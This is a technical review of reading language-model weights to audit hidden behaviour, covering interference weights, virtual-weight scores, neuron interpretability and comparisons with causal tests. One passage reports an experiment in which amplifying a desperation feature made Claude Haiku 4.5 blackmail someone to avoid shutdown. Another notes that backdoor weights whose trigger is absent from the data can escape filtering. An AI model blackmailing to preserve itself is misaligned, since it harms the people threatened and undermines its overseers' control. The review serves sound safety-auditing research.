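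Targeted search can find a rare behaviour with far fewer inputs if it makes the behaviour more common among the inputs it tries. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the target output more likely than it is under the original distribution p. Multiplying each hit by p(x)/q(x) corrects the probability estimate for the change in distribution. If the behaviour occurs on 1% of inputs from q, 299 inputs are enough for a 95% chance of finding it, even if it occurs on only one in a million ordinary inputs. Finding such a q is difficult because the auditor has to know which output to look for and needs some way to tell whether the search is getting closer.

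More recent methods search over responses or activations. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* keeps the prompt fixed and looks for rare responses to it by concentrating on promising partial responses. It can't find an unknown trigger, because it never changes the prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) samples activations instead of texts. It also describes work that estimates rare events without sampling, by calculating how the network's weights transform a known distribution of inputs. So far that approach applies to wide MLPs with random weights, not to trained language models.

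Reading the weights can sometimes guide a search for inputs when gradients cannot. In the two-unit network, gradients on ordinary inputs don't help, but an auditor who reads the threshold from the weights can trigger unit 1 with a single test at x₁ = 12. In a language model, the auditor would still have to find a text that produces such a value.

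## Why can a large weight have no effect?

Unit 1 of the two-unit network has a large output weight that does nothing on ordinary inputs, because x₁ never reaches the threshold. Trained language models also contain many large weights with little effect, often for a different reason. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has features, so unrelated features end up connected. Anyone who reads a circuit from virtual weights (the direct connections found by multiplying the matrices between two components) will find these accidental connections among the useful ones. Researchers call virtual weights interference weights if they are useless or harmful and exist only because many connections share too few dimensions.

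### Connections nobody trained for

In the pentagon from "Toy Models of Superposition", five features share two dimensions. The network compresses its input x to h = Wx and then reads the features back with Wᵀ, so the virtual weights from input features to output features are the entries of

U = WᵀW.

A network that only had to copy its input would ideally have ones on the diagonal of U and zeros elsewhere. The pentagon's U has ones on the diagonal, but its other 20 entries are 0.31 or −0.81. These entries are the overlaps between the five directions, which cannot all be perpendicular in a plane.

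Adding dimensions reduces these overlaps, but some remain as long as there are more features than dimensions. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the squares of the off-diagonal entries of U add up to at least n²/d − n. For the pentagon this minimum is 7.5, and the squares of its 20 off-diagonal entries add up to exactly that. For 100 features in 20 dimensions the minimum is 400, spread over 9,900 entries, so a typical entry is about 0.2 in size. Training can influence which pairs of features overlap, but it can't bring the total below the minimum without shrinking or dropping features.

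Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a network of this size, with each feature active 2% of the time, and asked which entries of U belong to the copying circuit. They consider two definitions of interference:

- Each observed weight is the sum of an ideal weight, which the model would have if it didn't need to compress its features, and an interference weight.
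- A weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss.

Suppose the ideal weight from a feature to its own output is 1 and the observed weight is 0.8. The difference of −0.2 is interference under the definition based on ideal weights, but the whole observed weight is real under the definition based on loss, because the network would copy the feature less well without it. Nobody knows the ideal weights of a trained language model, so the definition based on loss is easier to test on individual weights.

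The team also trained a second copy of the network from a different random seed. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, whereas the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still did not. Comparing two copies could therefore reveal interference without running either network on data, but an auditor rarely has two independently trained copies of a model. Weights for a function that only one copy had learned would also look like interference.

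In the copying network, the useful weights are mostly the large ones. They are harder to identify in real models, because a single feature's useful and accidental weights can overlap in size. Anthropic researchers had seen this overlap in a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text. Olah and colleagues reproduced it by compressing a more complicated circuit, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, but could not make it last until training fully converged.

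Another variant, which matters more directly to an auditor, contained two sets of 100 features each, and features from different sets were never active together. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. This is probably because interference between two features doesn't increase the training loss if they never occur together. An unusual input that combined them could activate some of the largest accidental connections in the network. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. They still think it likely that alignment research can mostly ignore interference, but they add that this claim needs serious scrutiny and present all their findings with low confidence.

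### A small transformer written out in full

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a real language model. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 1,024 neurons. They replaced the neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a second model trained to predict the MLP layer's output from its input. They then multiplied out every connection between the model's tokens, positions, features and logits.

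With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and texts of up to 1,024 positions, there are 5,120 possible inputs. The virtual weights fall into six families:

| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logit, directly | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature, directly | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
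| Input to input, setting the attention of one of four heads | 104.9 million |
| Total | 331.4 million |

The expanded model computes the same outputs as the original if a correction makes up for the transcoder's errors. It has over 100 times as many weights, because each pair has its own weight instead of sharing the 256 dimensions with every other pair. Those weights can't vary independently, so a change that helps one pair usually changes others too.

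### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues give each virtual weight two scores. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's output:

effectiveness = ½ · E[Var_p(a)].

Here a lists the weight's contribution to every logit, p is the model's probability for each token, Var_p is the variance of the contributions when each token counts in proportion to its probability, and E is the average over a body of text. The score approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w that leads straight to the logit of token j, it reduces to

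½ · w² · E[s² · pⱼ · (1 − pⱼ)],

where s is the activation of the source. If s is 1, a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.0002. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, over 500 times as much. A large weight therefore has almost no effect if its target is very improbable whenever its source is active.

Effectiveness doesn't indicate whether the change improves the prediction. For that, Turner and colleagues use helpfulness, the average rise in the loss when they remove the weight. For a weight to a logit, it is

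E[ln(1 − pⱼ · (1 − e^(−sw))) + s·w·1(j comes next)].

If s·w is 1 and pⱼ is 0.3, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 when j comes next and lowers it by 0.21 when another token does. The weight then helps on average only if j comes next more than 21% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so establishing whether one helps on average takes a lot of text. For weights that lead to logits, this formula takes little compute. The other families need much more, so the researchers estimated their helpfulness from samples.

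### From "IN" to "utions"

One word in the training text's all-capitals paper titles is ACETYLCHOLINE. The model correctly predicts its last token, "E", after "IN", although none of the three paths to the output favours "E" most. The direct path adds most to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". All three also raise "E" somewhat, and their combined effect is enough to make it the model's prediction.

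The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect the weight has is harmful. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN", because other contributions to the logits keep the probability of "utions" low. Sorting the same weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and the top of the list consists of plausible continuations in capitals.

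For "IN", the median virtual weight is about a third the size of the largest, but the median effectiveness is only a ten-thousandth of the maximum. Many weights of similar size therefore differ greatly in effectiveness.

Some large weights are useful. For example, one feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its most negative weights suppress tokens in the Latin alphabet, such as "European". Sorting these weights by effectiveness barely changes the list. Sorting only partly helps with a feature for the ends of French and other European words. Its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script, and sorting moves these down the list but leaves some other harmful weights near the top.

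A large weight can also have no effect because another path cancels it. One feature is active at line breaks in blocks of computer code, but its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text. Position information also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by 0.993 on average, so their sum is roughly constant. The weights that matter most are negative, and a list of the largest positive weights would not include them. They come from other whitespace tokens and keep the feature inactive where attention alone would activate it.

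### How many weights remain?

Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families. Both helpful and harmful weights appeared across the whole range of sizes, but effectiveness separated them better than size did. The least effective weights made no difference, the middle range contained both helpful and harmful weights, and the most effective weights were helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight had an effectiveness score at least ten times that of any harmful one.

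They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The trained model has a loss of 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing evenly among 4,096 tokens.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss | Weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 nats | 182 million |
| 70% | 0.01 nats | 99 million |
| 85% | 0.07 nats | 50 million |

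Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage. But even the 50 million weights left after the largest cut in the table are about 17 times the original model's parameter count. Keeping only 1% of the weights, which is close to the size of the original model, made performance much worse.

A more accurate score probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, so a filter that kept every helpful weight would still leave well over 100 million. However, Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights, about 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6% account for 99%. The 2.43% figure is the most encouraging in the study, but it adds up the effects of weights removed one at a time. Removing many at once could do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, as it did with the backup heads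 of the IOI circuit. Finding the right 8 million would also require calculating the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of computation even for this tiny model.

### The filter needs data

Virtual weights can be calculated from matrices alone, but calculating their effectiveness requires data. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens of text, over five times as many as they had used to train the model. About 16 million virtual weights had an effectiveness of exactly zero. A zero can mean that a weight is useless, or that the text never activated its source.

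This filter can keep a weight that matters only rarely. The score is an average over tokens, so a weight that changed the prediction by 1 nat on one of the 537 million tokens would score about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹. The threshold for removing 85% of the weights was 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the filter would keep this weight. It could still remove a function spread over many weights that each have a small effect. It would also remove any weight that serves only a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the text. The attacker's training data would contain the trigger, but an auditor who uses ordinary text would remove the backdoor along with the interference.

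### Scaling virtual weights by coactivation

Calculating the effect of each weight on the output becomes impractical in larger models. Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer model, which makes roughly 50 trillion pairs of features. They therefore used cheaper scores based on how often two features are active together. One of them, expected residual attribution (ERA), is Vᵢⱼ × E[1(aⱼ > 0) · aᵢ], which leaves out any contribution through attention heads. The target-weighted version (TWERA) is

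Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢ · aⱼ] / E[aⱼ],

which gives more weight to cases where the target is strongly active. Weak activations often respond to a mixture of concepts, so they are less informative.

Suppose a source feature is active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, with strength 2. The targets in the table have strength 1 whenever they are active.

| Virtual weight | Tokens with target active | Tokens with both active | ERA | TWERA |
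|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.2 |

Both scores are zero for the largest weight, because its two features are never active together. ERA scores the two connections of weight 1 equally, while TWERA gives a higher score to the one whose target is active only when the source is. But TWERA also ranks the weight of 0.1 above one of the weights of 1. Ameisen and colleagues saw this in practice, where many tiny virtual weights had high TWERA values. A TWERA ranking therefore partly reflects correlation, and a high value doesn't guarantee that steering one feature would change the other.

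The scores did make the connections easier to read. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights connected it to unrelated concepts. Sorting by TWERA removed many of these and kept the connections to a similar feature and to one for ultimate frisbee. Ameisen and colleagues also tried keeping only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, and found that most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. For example, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 promotes answers that end in 5. This method doesn't rescale the weights, but it still requires someone to choose the problems.

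Both scores fail on inhibition. If one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so their connection scores zero even though it causes the suppression. A safety feature that blocks some behaviour could have such connections. Effectiveness handles them better because Turner and colleagues recalculate the target's activation without the weight. If a weight contributes −3 to a feature that would otherwise have an activation of 2, the feature is inactive. Removing the weight raises its activation from 0 to 2, and the score reflects that change.

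### Are neurons better units?

Turner and colleagues suspect that so many useful weights remain because tokens and features are the wrong units. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens that end words raises the logits of 1,000 tokens that begin words. Connecting the tokens directly takes a million weights. With one unit for "a word has ended" and another for "begin a word", it takes only 2,001 weights, with 1,000 into the first unit, one between the two, and 1,000 out of the second.

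Neurons are an obvious alternative to learned features. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons are already readable, and that those that seem to combine unrelated concepts usually began with one concept and extended to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, counting positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one function and on how many weak activations one includes.

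Goodfire's technical paper in November tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is an easy contrast. Tigges and colleagues could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This result is more interesting for auditors because it means a good description can lead to inputs outside the sample that produced it. The team also found some neurons that really do combine unrelated roles.

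Shone and Dunlap argue in Part 1 of their study that researchers have paid too much attention to what activates a neuron and too little to what it outputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This helps static analysis, because a neuron's output direction is a fixed part of the weights. Part 2 uses neurons with consistent outputs to look for hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Facts were harder to locate in single neurons, since making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, although most of those involved concepts related to the fact.

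The reply by inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons per token but a smaller share of the neurons they have. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose. It also rose in the three other families of models without expert layers, by a factor of between 1.4 and 6.1.

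The reply also questions Goodfire's figure of 7.8% of neurons kept. The model's router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. One shared expert also processes every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept was about 18% under Goodfire's rule, or 12% with all of them ranked together. In two other models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router having already sorted the tokens.

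### What a better basis would leave unsolved

Readable neurons would make both ends of a virtual weight easier to understand, but they wouldn't remove interference between them. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression similar to superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs it much more and interference everywhere would cause too much noise. That would leave a lot of interference in the connections between neurons, even if the neurons themselves are readable. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, which all write to the same 768 dimensions of the residual stream. The direct connections between neurons in different layers amount to over 620 million virtual weights.

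The problem doesn't depend on a poor choice of features. The weight from "IN" to "utions" has it, even though that weight connects two tokens and it is clear what each represents. Replacing the 4,096 features in Turner and colleagues' model with its 1,024 neurons would reduce the number of virtual weights from 331 million to about 240 million. About 210 million of those don't involve features or neurons, so the dispute over units doesn't affect them. Interpreting them would require a better way of grouping tokens and positions, or of describing what the attention heads do.

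Better units would not remove the need for data either. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features, but they still traced their circuits with gradients, which requires running the model on chosen inputs.

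## When do weight readings agree with causal tests?

Separating useful weights from interference requires data, but a weight reading may still predict the result of an intervention. Researchers test this by measuring the same components both ways and comparing the results.

### Scoring agreement

The Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings of n components:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

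where d is the difference between a component's two ranks. The Jaccard index compares only the components that each method selects, such as its top three. The two scores can disagree completely. Suppose two methods rank 20 components:

| Components | Ranks by method 1 | Ranks by method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| D, E, F | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| The other 14 | 7 to 20 | 7 to 20, in the same order |

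Suppose a weight reading and a causal test rank the same 20 components. The three that one method ranks highest are ranked fourth to sixth by the other, and vice versa, so six components differ by three ranks each. The other 14 ranks match. Σd² is then 54 and Spearman's ρ is 0.96, but the two top threes share no components, so their Jaccard index is 0. With 144 components and the same six differences, ρ would be 0.9999. A high correlation can therefore come mostly from components that neither method would put in a circuit.

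Something similar happens with real weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 between the projection kernel and the composition score over all head pairs in GPT-2 small, but correlations of −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure. Part of the drop comes from the selection, which discards pairs that score low on both measures. In the example above, the six top components alone have a ρ of −0.54. Still, an analyst would build a circuit from the top pairs, and those differ between the two measures.

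For comparison, two data-dependent methods can agree closely. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, a 2026 comparison of attention heads with brain recordings, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.983 between attribution patching and activation patching in Llama-3.1-70B. The two methods shared 19 of their top 20 heads (95%), which gives a Jaccard index of 0.90. Two random sets of 20 heads from GPT-2 small's 144 would have an average index of about 0.07.

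### Heads that turn countries into capitals

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, started from the token-pair scores that vocabulary projection gives for an OV matrix. They chose a relation, such as country to capital, and tested word pairs that express it instead of reading the highest scores. A head's static score is the share of pairs for which the right answer is among the tokens the head promotes most for the first word (the top 10 for most relations and models, or the top 25 in Llama). A head that succeeds on 30 of 100 country-capital pairs, such as "France" and "Paris", scores 0.3.

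Elhelo and Geva ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether each head's output promoted "London". In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores computed from the weights and those measured from the outputs had a correlation of 0.85 for country to capital and 0.95 for copying names. For the last letter of a word, the correlation was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself, and 0.36 when it could attend to the rest of the prompt. They conclude that some heads switch operations depending on context.

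The causal test removed the heads with the highest static scores, up to 150 of them in Pythia-12B. The table gives the model's accuracy on four of the relations:

| Relation | All heads present | Heads chosen from weights removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
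| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Removing the capital heads left accuracy on other relations unchanged, at about 0.9. Removing the comparative heads reduced it from 0.92 to 0.63, so that set was less specific. Because the heads were removed together, the results show that each set matters, but not that every head in it does. The drops were often smaller in the Llama models.

In GPT-2 small, Elhelo and Geva's method found all the known Name Mover and Negative Name Mover Heads, along with 25 other heads that perform similar operations. If the reference list is the three Name Movers and two Negative Name Movers, the Jaccard index is at most 5/30, or 0.17, even though the method missed none of them. The extra heads may be false positives, or they may serve related tasks, as Elhelo and Geva suggest. Their score uses only the OV matrix, so it indicates what a head would write about a token but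 not when the head would attend to it.

### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component, others often partly compensate for the loss. This effect, called self-repair, makes interventions a less reliable standard for judging weight readings, because removing an important component may do little harm. The Backup Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit are a well-known example.

Suppose component A adds 4 to the correct answer's logit, and component B subtracts a quarter of whatever A adds. Together they contribute 3. Removing A also removes B's −1, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 4. B follows the same rule before and after the removal, although the rise in its contribution from −1 to 0 looks like compensation for the loss of A.

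Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is how self-repair works. A single deletion can't show whether a component switches on after damage or always responds in proportion to its input, so they changed the signal gradually.

### A graded intervention

The experiment asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to judge whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed attribute. For each model, the team kept the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. They then measured the difference between the average logits of the correct and incorrect answer words.

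Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose components. They looked for neurons, attention output channels and singular directions whose write vectors promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "lie". Interventions then identified a core of one or two neurons in each model. Swapping the core's activations for those from the partner statement removed 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. The team had first noticed these neurons in activations, where they sharply separate true from false statements, but the weight scan also found them.

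The graded intervention sets a core neuron's activation to

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2,

where m is the midpoint of its activations on the two statements, Δ is the partner's activation minus the original's, and λ is the dose. If the neuron's activation is 6 on the original statement and 2 on its partner, then m is 4 and Δ is −4:

| Dose λ | Activation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Unchanged |
| 0 | 4 | Midpoint, no information about truth |
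| −1 | 2 | Swapped with the partner |
| −2 | 0 | Zero ablation |

Zero ablation goes twice as far past the midpoint as a full swap here, and the dose would be different for another pair of statements. Replacing an activation with its average has the same problem. In the IOI circuit, it produced doses beyond ±1 for 8% of prompt pairs in head 9.9 and 40% in head 9.6. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the choice of replacement value can change the circuit that a search finds, and these differences in dose may be one reason.

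At each dose, the team measured the contribution of every candidate direction downstream of the core. They swapped the direction's activation for its value on the partner statement, within the same altered model, and recorded how much the logit gap shrank. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contributions were roughly linear:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ is the direction's coupling to the core. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, which makes those directions counterweights to the core, and positive for the other 16. One Gemma neuron had a slope of −0.727. On the fitted line, this neuron reduces the logit gap by about 0.9 in the unmodified model, has no effect at a dose of about −0.3, and increases the gap by about 0.5 at a dose of −1.

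Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. A quadratic curve predicted them better, so the linear rule is an approximation, and the response levels off beyond −1. But the counterweights clearly oppose the core before any intervention, and weakening the core reduces that opposition. Changes in normalization, which earlier work had proposed as a partial cause of self-repair, explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked. They don't rule out that a component with no coupling in the unmodified model could switch on after an ablation.

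### Predicting the coupling from weights

Ahmad and colleagues then tried to predict the size of each slope without running the model. They computed the cosine similarity between the core's write vector and the vectors through which a downstream direction reads the stream, and compared it with 2,000 random readers in the same layer. They call the result the wiring alignment. Its Spearman correlation with the size of the slope was positive in all four models:

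| Model | Downstream directions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 0.555 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 0.815 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 0.729 |

This is some of the most direct evidence that weights predict causal influence, but the prediction is limited. The alignment ranks directions but doesn't estimate the slope. It also has no sign, so an analyst can't use it to tell a counterweight from a direction that passes the core's signal on. It covers only the direct path from the core and leaves out influence through attention patterns.

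The alignment also correlates with a direction's effect in the unmodified model, at 0.68 to 0.86. That effect is hard to separate from the direction's coupling, because at a dose of 1 it equals own + γ. With the unmodified run left out of the fit, the alignment correlated with the slope at 0.43 to 0.83, but this didn't fully separate the effect from the coupling. The alignment may therefore predict how much a direction matters to the verdict in general, and predict its coupling only as part of that.

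The order of layers matters too. One Qwen neuron had an alignment 14 standard deviations above the random average, higher than nearly any other in the study. But it was in the same layer as a core neuron, so it could not receive that neuron's output, and its slope was 68 times smaller than expected from its alignment. Such false positives are easy to exclude because the architecture determines which components can influence which others.

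The number of false alarms among all of a model's neurons is harder to estimate, because the experiment tested only directions already associated with words about truth and started from a core known to affect the verdict. Wang has broader but weaker evidence from GPT-2 small. When the write and read vectors of a neuron pair had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5, the two neurons' activity on ordinary text had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. But correlated activity doesn't establish that one neuron drives the other.

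### The composition score on ten heads

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the graded experiment on the IOI circuit, using Name Mover Heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the ten heads in later layers of the published circuit, seven followed the linear rule, all as counterweights. The Negative Name Mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, seven times the size of the next. Two Backup Name Movers, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes too close to zero to distinguish from no coupling.

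For these ten heads, the Q-composition score with the core had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with the size of the slope, compared with about −0.25 for K- and V-composition. Q-composition did no better than guessing when Yamagiwa and colleagues used it to pick out labelled IOI heads from the whole model, but that is a harder problem than ranking ten known heads by their response to a known core.

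Head 11.10's response to the core was curved because much of the signal reached it through head 10.7. When the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the core, the response became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled in size, from −0.070 to −0.270. The direct-path score alone would not show that head 10.7 was absorbing most of the response.

### WeightLens

A weight reading can also predict which inputs activate a component. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, developed a method called WeightLens that does this for transcoder features. It works in three steps:

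1. Multiply the feature's input vector by the token embeddings and keep the tokens with unusually high scores.
2. Find earlier features with unusually strong virtual weights to this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
3. Run each token through the model by itself and keep the ones that activate the feature.

The last step makes the method partly data-dependent, but it needs far less data than the usual approach. That approach involves searching a large body of text for the passages that activate a feature most strongly, then using a language model to describe them.

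The evaluation covered about 250 features per layer and used a language model as judge. WeightLens descriptions worked about as well as activation-based ones, or better, for writing new text that activates the feature. They did worse on purity, which measures whether the feature is active only on text that fits its description. A feature may respond to a token listed in its description and also to many contexts the description leaves out.

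WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B had especially few validated descriptions because most of its features depend on specific contexts. Activation-based methods also produced poor descriptions of the features without validated tokens, so the difficulty isn't unique to weight analysis.

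Even a feature that responds to a single word can be hard to identify from its direct token weights. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma is active on forms of "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct weights to it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", a nearly random list, and none of them activated it. Following the weights one step further back gave the right word, because the feature is strongly linked to one in layer 18 whose top tokens included "All", "all" and "ALL". A graph of the model's activity on "The team completed all" contained the same link.

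The single-token check can also reject useful links. One layer 3 feature is active on Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. It has a strong and plausible connection from a feature for "plots" and "plotted", but neither word alone activates the matplotlib feature. The word "receptor" does, so the validated description contains this less informative token. Golimblevskaia and colleagues could not tell from the weights alone whether the connection from the plotting words matters.

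These comparisons mostly concern what activates a feature. When the team tested whether changing a feature altered the output as its description predicted, both weight-based and activation-based descriptions scored low. The team suggests that other features can compensate when only one changes. An accurate description of what activates a feature is therefore weak evidence about its effect on the output.

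### Two features for "green"

A feature's downstream connections give more information about its effect. In a preliminary test at Anthropic, reported in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) examined two features that were active on the question "What is the color of grass?". Both features responded to text about green and promoted related tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

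The researchers ranked each feature's downstream connections by TWERA, which scales virtual weights by how often features are active together. The feature that had shown no effect when suppressed connected mostly to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. This suggested that it would matter when the model writes such codes, so the researchers asked for the hex value of green. This time, suppressing the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

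The team then collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when they suppressed it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, and scored the correct feature's rank from 0 for first place to 1 for last. Random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
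| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text plus downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, an improvement from 0.457 to 0.381 moves the correct feature from an average position of about 2.4 to 2.1. This gain is small, and ten groups are too few to estimate it precisely. The test also didn't include unscaled virtual weights, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the weights and how much from the activation statistics.

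Goel and colleagues also compared features related to desperation in a scenario where an AI assistant can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, which Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to do. Only one feature had downstream connections related to acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model blackmail when amplified. This is a single example, but it is useful to auditors because the features' activating text and promoted tokens had looked much the same.

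### Whole circuits

No published study seems to have measured how much a circuit derived only from weights overlaps with one derived by patching on the same model and task. Merullo and colleagues recovered much of the IOI circuit from composition scores but did not report an overlap score. Such a measurement would need a realistic upper limit. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, circuits found by the same patching method on separate samples had a Jaccard index of only 0.385, so a static method could score about as low against patching without being less reliable than patching.

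Removing a whole group of heads avoids the need for a reference list. Removing the community around the Induction Heads that Wang identified from GPT-2 small's weights destroyed nearly all of the model's copying ability, while removing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer destroyed a median of 1.9%. Removing only the five Induction Heads destroyed 60.8%. The other 25 heads had little effect when removed one at a time but evidently matter together, although some may contribute nothing. Grouping heads by their weights captured this joint contribution, which a search that removed heads individually would have missed.

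### Conditions for agreement

Weight readings have agreed best with causal tests when the static score covers the path the signal takes. For the country-to-capital relation, that path runs from a known word through a head's OV matrix to a known answer. In the true-or-false task, it runs directly from a core neuron to a later component. Predictions from weights are less reliable when the signal passes through other components or when context determines what a head does.

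Most of the successful comparisons also began with information that didn't come from the weights. Elhelo and Geva specified the relation to look for, Ahmad and colleagues confirmed the core by intervention, and Goel and colleagues started with features that were active on the prompt. Wang's work used a chosen behaviour only in the causal test, not in the grouping. In all these causal tests, the researchers knew which inputs would make the model use the function, so the results don't show how well weights predict the effects of a component that ordinary inputs never activate.

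## What is learned by changing weights and then running the model?

The comparisons so far paired an analysis of the weights with a separate causal test. Researchers can also copy, delete or split the weights directly and then run the altered model. They still have to choose inputs, but the units they test come from the weights.

### Editing a fact somewhere else

Editing a layer's weights can change a model's answer about a fact even if that layer never stored the fact, because the edit only has to override the old answer. Early work on factual knowledge treated finding a fact and editing it as one problem. In 2022 Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching to find the layers where GPT models recall facts, such as which city a landmark is in. They then changed facts by rewriting the weights of an MLP layer in that region, and the success of these edits seemed to confirm the location.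 A year later, Hase and colleagues found that edits in other layers often worked just as well, and that the patching result for a fact barely helped predict which layer would be best to edit.

### Copying weights from a tuned model

Weight Patching has the narrower aim of finding which weight changes produced a new ability. Suppose part A multiplies its input by a weight, and part B triples A's output. Fine-tuning raises A's weight from 0 to 1 and leaves B unchanged. On an input of 1, the base model outputs 0 and the tuned model outputs 3.

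| What the base model receives from the tuned model | Output |
|---|---|
| A's activation | 3 |
| B's activation | 3 |
| A's weights | 3 |
| B's weights | 0 |

Activation patching gives A and B the same score, although B only amplifies what A computed. Copying weights singles out A.

Sun and colleagues applied this to instruction following in three pairs of Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. A long answer has no single correct token to score, so they measured an internal signal instead. They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without an instruction, such as to write in capitals, and averaged the differences in the residual stream to get one direction. The two models in each pair differ in how closely their residual streams match this direction, and a component's score is the share of that difference it closes, as in activation patching.

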